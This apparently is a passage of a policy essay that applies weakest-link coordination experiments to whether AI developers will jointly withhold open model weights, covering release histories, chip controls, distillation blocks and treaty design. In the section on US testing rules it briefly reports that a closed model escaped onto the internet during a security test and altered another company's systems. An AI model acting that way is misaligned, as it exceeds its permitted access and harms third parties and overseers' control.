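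Setting an example works less reliably. In *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013) had one member of each group of four choose a number publicly before the rest, with the same payoffs as in the 1990 experiment. Some groups did well because the leader chose a high number and the others followed. Most still did badly, which Cartwright and colleagues blame mainly on the leaders. Leaders who volunteered were no more successful than those picked at random.

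They also mention an earlier experiment in which a leader read out a statement urging everyone to choose high numbers. The statement worked in pairs but failed in groups of ten. A leader's example removes doubt about only one person, so more doubt remains in larger groups.

### Growing a group slowly and choosing partners

Weber asked how any large group manages to coordinate if large groups always fail in the laboratory. One possible answer is that most start small. Weber started with pairs and grew them to groups of 12, nearly always adding one person at a time on a schedule that everybody knew.

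In nine of these groups, newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round. When these groups first reached 12 members, three still had a minimum of 7, three had minimums of 3, 4 and 5, and three had fallen to 1. All five groups that started with 12 members also ended at 1, as did three groups that grew at the same pace but whose newcomers knew nothing about earlier rounds.

This suggests starting an agreement on open weights with the two or three most capable developers and admitting others as they catch up. Each newcomer would need to see evidence that the existing members had kept to the agreement. But nobody controls when developers catch up. Several may become capable in the same month, and they can undermine the agreement whether or not they have joined it. In a related experiment, Weber let four people manage the growth of their groups, and all four added members too quickly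 at first. Two started again more slowly and succeeded.

Letting people choose whom they played with was the most effective remedy. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011) ran 30 rounds with groups of eight, using van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs. Three of eight groups reached the best outcome, a minimum of 7, for a while when everybody had to play together, and four drifted down towards 1. When any two people interacted only if both agreed, nine of ten groups reached a minimum of 7 within ten rounds. Free choice of partners was just as effective in groups of 24.

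It worked because players who contributed more excluded those who contributed less. In any round, a player who had contributed the least among someone's partners had a 38.5% chance of being dropped by a partner who had contributed more. Players almost never dropped a partner who had contributed at least as much as they had. About 72% of the excluded low contributors then raised their contributions, and most were soon back in the group.

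Exclusion is much less useful against a developer who publishes dangerous weights. In the experiment, dropping a careless partner also meant that their low number no longer affected your result. A developer can refuse to work with a careless rival but is still exposed to the misuse of that rival's model. The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), adds that free choice of partners helps even when the excluded person loses nothing material. Disapproval may explain part of this effect, or careful players may have less to fear once they can protect themselves, but only disapproval would apply to open weights.

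### What students can show about AI companies

These experiments show how people behave when everyone would prefer full cooperation. The experimenters created that preference by choosing the payoffs, so the results can't establish whether AI developers share it.

The subjects also had equal stakes, while real developers range from companies that earn billions from closed models to ones that depend on free releases to get noticed. Such differences probably make coordination harder, since the most reluctant developer sets the group's level of restraint and has the least to gain from it, but these experiments did not test this.

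In other ways, companies have an advantage over students. The open models that matter most probably come from only a handful of developers, so the results for groups of three or six are more relevant than those for 15. Companies can also talk at length, hire analysts and study what their rivals have published. Devetag and Ortmann conclude from the many successful remedies that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They also acknowledge that researchers in this field have paid little attention to whether their results apply to the real world, so their conclusion about coordination outside the laboratory is an educated guess.

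Closeness between players may also matter. In *The Surprising Capacity of the Company You Keep* (Gächter, Starmer and Tufano, 2019), groups whose members felt closer to one another did better in weakest-link games, mainly because they expected more effort from each other. Most standard experiments use anonymous strangers, so they may understate what colleagues who know one another can achieve. This finding is more encouraging for companies in the same city than for rivals in the United States and China.

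Finally, a student who chooses 1 can choose 7 in the next round, whereas a developer that publishes its weights can be more careful with its next model but can't make the published one unavailable. Laboratory groups that fell to the lowest choice rarely recovered without help, though they could have, and a group of developers would have even less chance to learn from its mistakes.

### What rivals did when a developer held back

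The classic case is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the weights of the largest version because it feared misuse, then published them 264 days after the announcement, by Commey's count.

Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, trained a copy and planned to publish it, but decided against it after talking to OpenAI staff and others. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own copy in August, arguing that many other people could have made one. Persuading one developer therefore didn't keep the capability out of circulation, though a comparable model still took about six months to appear. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

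Something similar happened with image generators in 2022. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to a limited number of users in April, and Google described its Imagen model in May but did not release it, citing the potential for misuse. In August, the start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which anyone with a good graphics card could run. OpenAI dropped its waiting list the following month, saying it had improved its safety systems, though a free competitor must have made restricting access less attractive. OpenAI did not publish DALL-E 2's weights.

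In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss to run more safety tests. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 on the same day, and Alibaba published Qwen3 Thinking two weeks later. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August. Its rivals evidently did not wait, but a launch takes time to prepare. They had probably set their dates before they heard about the delay, so they had little opportunity to copy OpenAI or take advantage of the delay.

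Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, which gave rivals more time to react. About five months later, Z.AI offered a more widely available alternative, GLM-5.3, though it too had first limited access to vetted partners. Z.AI may have been partly following Anthropic's example in starting with restricted access, or it may have reached the idea independently.

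Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 shows why a delay alone is poor evidence of restraint. The company announced the model on 16 July 2026, offered hosted access immediately and published the weights eleven days later. The weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss had all come out on the day of the announcement. Eleven days would give defenders little time, but during them Moonshot was the only seller of a much-discussed new model. On 19 July, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Moonshot had stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing power. A company with more customers than it can serve loses less by letting others host its model. No rival could have built an equivalent in eleven days, so the case provides no evidence about whether others would have waited.

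Meta's change of course has had the largest effect on the supply of American open models. In 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were the best way forward, but in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta has since kept its flagship models closed, although it still publishes others, such as Muse Glimmer.

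Chinese developers did not follow Meta in holding back, and theirs are now the leading open-weight models. They were already publishing strong models before Meta changed its approach, so Meta's withdrawal did not prompt them to start. Safety may not have been Meta's main reason for holding back, since a company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in charging for it.

In each case where rivals had time to respond, at least one published something comparable within about six months. That fits the view that one developer's restraint delays a release but doesn't by itself lead others to hold back. But the record is biased towards cases where restraint failed, because developers that quietly decide against a release go unnoticed. If ten developers could have copied GPT-2 and eight chose not to, we would mostly know about the two that did.

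Rivals may also have had little reason to see these delays as sacrifices. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription income, user data and a company's hold over its customers, whether or not it improves security. When a closed developer calls its business model a safety measure, rivals learn little about what it would give up for safety. Postponing gpt-oss was a better signal, because OpenAI was delaying a product it had already decided to give away.

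### What developers gain by releasing

Developers have been fairly open about why they publish weights. According to Commey, Meta argued that businesses want models they can adapt, run cheaply and keep under their own control. Meta said Llama 3.1 405B cost about half as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and acknowledged that it would benefit from wide adoption. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did not reduce its revenue.

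DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a different reason in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that the company loses nothing by publishing research and models, and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work. DeepSeek might therefore lose standing and recruits, as well as users, if it withheld a model.

Suppliers of hardware and cloud computing have another interest in open weights. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, examines the first 25 signatories of the July open letter supporting them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the world needs both closed and open models at the frontier. Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years developing open-weight models and the ecosystem around them, which 吕 explains as a way to sell more chips and make its hardware the industry standard. Microsoft can sell computing power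 for open models while keeping its stake in OpenAI. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator need affordable models for start-ups that cannot train their own.

These are a journalist's interpretations, and later events weakened one of them. 吕 took OpenAI's absence from the letter as a sign that it was protecting its paid products before selling shares to the public, but OpenAI signed within weeks. It still sells its best models as closed products, so supporting other companies' right to publish weights evidently harms its business less than 吕 assumed.

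A developer can sincerely believe in openness while profiting from it. Zuckerberg said in July 2026 that open source gives people more power and keeps power from becoming concentrated. A developer that believes this and also thinks defenders need open models would see little benefit in developers holding back together.

The formulas of Qiu and colleagues help to explain why the same company may publish one model and sell the next. Suppose that a developer's gain in reputation from an open model is worth 80% of the model's performance, that running a model costs 10%, and that the developer gets half the revenue from a closed one. Outside specialists can improve the model if it is open, but preparing an open release costs more for a stronger model. The developer's payoff is then:

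| Starting performance | Fully open | Almost fully closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 2.0 | −0.04 | 0.80 |

The numbers are made up and the comparison leaves out partial openness, but the reversal shows how a model's strength can determine whether its developer holds it back. Qiu and colleagues find the same pattern in actual releases, such as Google publishing weaker models while keeping stronger ones closed.

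If this is right, developers may become less keen to publish weights as they catch up with the leaders, even if they don't become more worried about misuse. However, another developer could then become the leading open-weight developer, as Chinese companies did after Meta.

### Which motives leave room for trust

Whether trust can help depends on how the gain from releasing changes when rivals hold back. The table is a rough guide, since most developers have several motives and nobody outside a company knows how it weighs them:

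| Main motive | Example | Effect of rivals holding back | Likely game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning users or setting a standard | Meta's Llama | A lone releaser gains more | Prisoner's dilemma, if the developer also fears misuse |
| Selling chips | Nvidia | Joint restraint reduces sales | Deadlock |
| Belief that open models make people safer | Some supporters of the open letter | The perceived benefit of releasing remains | Deadlock |
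| Some goodwill, with serious concern about misuse | OpenAI's gpt-oss | The developer's own release would do the damage | Assurance game |

A developer in an assurance game needs reassurance that its rivals will hold back too, so specific pledges and a record of keeping them should help. A developer that sincerely believes openness is safer needs evidence of the risks instead. If its own tests showed that a model could help someone start an epidemic, the developer might come to value joint restraint, which would put it in an assurance game too. Neither pledges nor evidence will do much to persuade a company whose main concern is market share.

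Developers in a prisoner's dilemma may still cooperate if they expect to face one another again. In the earlier example, each got 2 if all withheld and 1 if all released, while a lone releaser got 3. Suppose the others respond to a release by publishing all their later models. The first to release then gains 1 in this generation and loses 1 in every later one, so it has good reason to hold back if it cares about the future. But to carry out the threat, the others would have to publish dangerous models themselves. Any developer that holds back out of concern for public safety would find that hard to do, and rivals who know this may doubt the threat.

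Losing cooperation in later generations would not deter a company that is short-lived, about to fall behind for good, or able to profit from every release. Nvidia, for example, benefits when anyone publishes a popular model that runs on its chips, so it would gain if other developers carried out a threat to publish theirs. If a company in that position also had one of the most capable open models, the others would have to pay it to hold back or find somebody with the power to stop it.

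## Whether enforcement can reach the least cautious releaser

For most of the leading open-weight models, only the Chinese government can directly stop the developer from publishing the weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from doing so. Other governments have to act indirectly, by making rules for developers, websites and users on their own territory or by restricting what foreign developers need to build a strong model. Under the minimum rule, these measures achieve little unless they change what the least cautious developer does, even if everyone else complies.

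### Testing rules and bans at home

The US government runs a voluntary programme to review AI models before release. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that little is known about the programme except that it apparently leaves out open-weight models. Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association, had campaigned against restricting these models. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea but thinks the exemption is a mistake. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, which could then have skipped the review.

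A compulsory test would close this gap for Meta, Amazon and any other developer that American law can reach. But the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. If a Chinese developer released a more capable, untested model, people who wanted to misuse AI would use that one instead.

MacCarthy proposes requiring every model, foreign or domestic, to pass the test before it can enter the American market. This would reduce what a developer gains by releasing a model that hasn't passed. In the earlier example, the fifth developer gave up 1 by withholding and got back only 0.8 from joint restraint. If losing American users removed more than a fifth of its gain from releasing, it would prefer to withhold, provided the others did too.

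Nobody knows how much Chinese developers would lose. They give their weights away, so they depend less on American customers than a carmaker would. But their models are popular. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight.

A ban on all business use of Chinese models would be cruder. A developer would lose its American customers whether or not its model was safe, so it would have no reason to test the model or remove dangerous knowledge from it. As Amodei pointed out, the ban also would not stop people who misuse the models.

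### Hosting sites and cloud providers

MacCarthy notes that people who want to misuse a model would normally download its weights from a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban could reach all of these. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about guns, yet gun bans have improved public safety in many countries.

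Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different misusers, because removing a model from a site deters casual misusers more than determined ones. If a site removed a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b after three days, people would already have downloaded it about 300,000 times, and any of them could repost it. A Chinese developer could also use ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting platform.

Rules for cloud providers could do more, at least for the largest models. A criminal who cannot afford 64 specialised chips has to rent them or pay a company that already runs the model. A government could require these companies to check who their customers are and to refuse models that had failed a safety test. Unlike most measures, these rules would still work after a model's release. They would not stop anyone from running a small model on a home computer, and they would push some customers towards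 foreign providers. MacCarthy concedes that offshore facilities are the real enforcement problem and thinks the solution is cooperation with China.

### What chip controls can and cannot do

Chip controls have no effect on a model that is already public. A copy of Kimi K3 works just as well if Moonshot can't buy more chips. The controls can only delay or weaken later models.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. In announcing it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, explained that remote computing should not be a way around the limits on shipping chips. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for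 AI.)

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units on an official scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H200 chips. A Chinese company could stay below that limit and still serve some customers, but it would struggle to train a leading model. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying American companies.

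This kind of enforcement does not need the consent of the least cautious developer, and it applies to all Chinese developers at once. But the limit applies to one data centre or a linked group of them, so a developer might avoid it by renting smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected providers, although training a model across them would be difficult. A developer might also use Chinese chips.

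Early reports suggest that enforcement has a real effect. Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases and expects this to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The report relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has not lost all that access yet. Losing it would hurt Moonshot because the company rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of Reuters reporting, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*.

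A simple calculation gives an idea of what a longer interval is worth. Suppose each new open model is three months behind the best closed model on the day it comes out, and then falls a further month behind every month until its successor arrives:

| Time between releases | Lag at release | Lag just before the next release | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months |
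| 12 months | 3 months | 15 months | 9 months |

Doubling the interval adds three months to the average lag. It would add more if a chip shortage also made each new model weaker.

These figures assume that Moonshot is the only releaser, but misusers would switch to the next-best open model, which limits how much delay the controls can cause. Amazon's Ergo was only about six months behind the leading closed models on Raschka's measure. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives nine months as its upper estimate of how far Chinese developers could fall behind. If they all fell that far behind, Ergo would be the most capable open model. After the first three months or so, slowing Chinese developers further would achieve nothing unless American developers held back too. Chip controls would therefore be more useful combined with compulsory tests for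 American open models, which the current review apparently exempts.

The controls may also make Chinese developers more eager to publish their weights. Webster points out that a company with few chips struggles to serve users and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes its weights, others can serve the users. To illustrate with invented numbers, if chip controls reduced a developer's capability from 0.9 to 0.8 on the earlier scale but its caution also fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the hazard would rise slightly, from 0.63 to 0.64.

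The November rule also formally abolished an export control on model weights that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025. The Trump administration had never enforced the control, which exempted published weights.

### Cutting off distillation

Closed-model companies can also block accounts that seem to be collecting outputs to train a rival model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened these blocks. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the blocks and the new chip rule are delaying major releases, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. In the summer, the US government also considered sanctions against Chinese companies accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

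It is too early to tell how much each measure contributes. Faisal reports that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until early 2027 or later. The chip rule had been in force for only a week when this news came out, and existing data centres still had most of their 90 days left. The rule probably did not start the delay, though it may well lengthen it. Distillation blocks and older chip restrictions are more likely causes, as are ordinary problems in training a model with about 3 trillion parameters.

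Blocking distillation can widen the gap between closed and open models, but it does much less to widen the gaps among open models. Once a developer publishes a strong model, others can run it themselves and train on its outputs, and no provider can cut off their access. The least cautious developer can therefore catch up with any better model that is public.

### What Beijing gains from openness

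At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese president Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source, openness and sharing. Webster concludes that the Chinese government wants both development and security and has not yet decided how to balance them, though some observers took the speech as a firm endorsement of open weights whatever the risks. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed. Xi's speech also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Chinese rules on generative AI likewise give equal weight to development and security.

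The Chinese government has so far let the releases continue, and Webster suggests several possible reasons. Open models have spread Chinese technology around the world, which may improve opinions of China and bring customers to its cloud companies. They help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also put pressure on American companies' prices while the United States is trying to hold China back with chip controls.

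Webster thinks dissidents' use of open models is unlikely to lead the Chinese Communist Party to restrict them, though many people expect it to. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese people online has to get past identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI. The strongest models also need expensive hardware, and their developers have already built in some political limits.

Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason. American and British evaluators had found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking, so Beijing may have seen little to worry about in July. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as the risks of open models approach those of Claude Mythos, China might decide, as the United States had, that such models are too dangerous to release. GLM-5.3 came much closer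 to that level in September. But Moonshot was able to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so Chinese developers do not seem to have reached whatever limit Beijing has in mind.

If the Chinese government did decide to act, coordination might become easier, because two governments need less confidence in each other than five developers do. But a government also counts benefits that a company would ignore, such as influence abroad, and these make it less willing to hold back. Beijing would also have no American restraint to match at present. MacCarthy argues that Washington has given away a bargaining chip by exempting open models from its own review.

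### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China launched a dialogue on AI when Donald Trump hosted Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026, but left their competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). They also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

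Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

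The clearest result was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that America's technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which gives little reason for joint restraint. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions a broader agreement on safety but gives no details of the guardrails. No reported outcome of either summit limits the publication of weights.

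The exchange of testing methods could still be useful if it led to a definite limit of the kind that helped groups in Carlsson and colleagues' experiments. The incident channel would help less with open weights, because an alert about a published model comes too late to stop its release.

Washington's two approaches may also conflict. It published the new chip rule just before the Shenzhen summit, and analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that such restrictions could test a fragile détente. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

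### Treaties that wait for the right members

A treaty can deal with the fear of being the only one to hold back by including a minimum-participation clause, under which it takes effect only when enough countries have joined. The payoffs from the release game show how this helps. *B* is again a country's benefit from joint restraint and *c* is what it gives up by withholding:

| | All others join | Somebody refuses |
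|---|---|---|
| Promise to withhold whatever others do | *B* − *c* | −*c* |
| Sign a treaty that needs everyone | *B* − *c* | 0 |
| Refuse to sign | 0 | 0 |

If a country's *B* is greater than its *c*, signing the treaty can only help it. It no longer has to guess what the others will do, because it owes nothing until they have all signed. But if any country's *c* is greater than its *B*, that country will still refuse, and the treaty will never take effect.

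The clause also has to require signatures from the right countries. Suppose ten countries negotiate a treaty, but only three of them have developers that can publish dangerous models. If any eight signatures are enough, the treaty could take effect with two of those three missing. Requiring those three by name would be better, even if no other country joined. The drafters would have to update the list as other countries caught up.

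Past treaties have either set a participation threshold or named countries that must all ratify. To enter into force, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. A threshold made sense because emissions add up, so a treaty that covers most consumption achieves most of the benefit. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names 44 countries that must all ratify it. It opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force because several of them have not ratified it. A treaty on model weights would need something closer to the test-ban treaty's clause, and would run the same risk of giving each named country a veto.

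Caparrós and Finus, who studied agreements to supply weakest-link goods, find that identical countries do not need one because each is willing to match the others. Countries that differ could benefit from an agreement, because the least willing country would otherwise set a level too low for the rest. But without payments, that country has no reason to do more, and the agreement fails. If the others can compensate it, the differences between countries can make cooperation easier, because those that gain most can share their gains.

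Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that neither the United States nor China signed it. Google and Meta did not sign it either. The Call may help its members develop common tests, but the government with the most power over the leading open-weight developers is not a member, and the Call offers no payment that might persuade that government to join.

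### How richer countries paid to end smallpox

Smallpox eradication is probably the best example of countries paying for the weakest links. The economist Scott Barrett has analysed it as a weakest-link problem. A country could eliminate the disease at home, but travellers could bring it back as long as it survived anywhere. Every country therefore had to keep vaccinating until the last one had eliminated it.

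The United States had not had a case of smallpox since 1949, but by the late 1960s it was spending around $150 million a year on vaccination and other precautions. The World Health Organization's intensified campaign began in 1967 and cost about $300 million in total. Countries that still had the disease paid roughly two-thirds of this, and foreign donors paid the rest. The United States could have paid for the whole campaign alone and recovered the money within two years. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

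Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for states that gain so much from a public good that they will provide it whatever others contribute. Under the weakest-link rule, a rich country can't provide the good just by being careful itself, but it can pay for precautions elsewhere. Rivals can cooperate on such a project, as the smallpox eradication campaign showed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed the campaign and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States supplied money and experts.

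Paying for restraint in releasing model weights is harder than paying for smallpox eradication, partly because preparations for a release are hard to detect. Almost everyone who caught smallpox developed a distinctive rash, so health workers could find the remaining cases and check that a country was free of the disease. Preparations for a model release are more like polio, in which most infections cause no obvious illness. The campaign against polio missed its original target date of 2000 by a wide margin. A developer can train a model and plan to publish it without outsiders noticing, so a donor could be paying for restraint that was about to end.

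Once smallpox was gone, countries could also stop vaccinating and donors could stop paying. Payments for restraint would have to continue, since new developers keep becoming capable. Mistakes in the smallpox campaign could also be corrected, because health workers could contain an outbreak if the disease returned to a country.

The most important difference is probably that no country profited from smallpox. The countries where it survived wanted to get rid of it but lacked money, vaccine or trained staff, which donors helped provide. China has the skill and resources to hold back a release, but it allows releases because it benefits from them. Other countries would have to compensate it for the lost benefits, which could cost far more than vaccine.

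The Montreal Protocol is a closer precedent in this respect because some countries did profit from the chemicals it restricted. Its members encouraged reluctant countries to join by creating a fund to cover the extra costs developing countries faced in switching to substitutes, and by restricting trade in the chemicals with non-members. However, a company could switch to another refrigerant and still sell refrigerators, while a developer that has to keep a model private may lose what made people choose the model.

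It is also unclear what the United States could offer China. It could offer better chips, but Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could already buy under licence, because it was trying to build up its own industry. More advanced chips might be more tempting, but they would also help Chinese developers train the next model sooner, so a deal to restrain one release would speed up another. Helping China sell hosted access, or giving Chinese defenders early access to American security models, would avoid some of this problem, though American officials may find these offers just as hard to accept.

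### What enforcement would cost

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models, and told Hall that he did not see an alternative to openness. His doubt turns the weakest-link argument against enforcement, since a rule that reaches only the careful developers burdens them and their users without stopping the least cautious one. Stoica also objects to leaving the most powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. That concern would grow if the rules did reach every developer, because users who distrusted those companies would have no other source.

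Research would suffer too. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers working on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. They can use open models instead. A licensing scheme could exempt such researchers, but somebody would have to decide who qualified, and people outside well-known institutions would probably find it hardest to prove that they did.

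Restrictions would also raise prices. When weights are public, any company with servers can offer the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) makes this point while proposing a way to get more open models that have passed safety tests. Leading American companies want Congress to give them an antitrust safe harbour, which would legally protect them when they cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation. Under the proposal, a company that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations.

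The proposed safe harbour is meant to help the United States compete with China, but it could also make enforcement less disruptive. If businesses and researchers had a good supply of tested open models, they would lose less when a government restricted an untested one. Chinese developers would also gain less from publishing, since some of their users would switch. However, someone seeking to misuse a model could still choose the most dangerous Chinese one, so the safe harbour would not replace an agreement with Beijing.

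Scheduled releases might also increase the risk. The companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, and regular releases would give other developers more to learn from. A schedule could also pressure evaluators to approve a model in time. The independent tests would therefore need a strict limit that could not be relaxed to meet the deadline, and a company that missed a release because its model failed would need to keep its legal protection.
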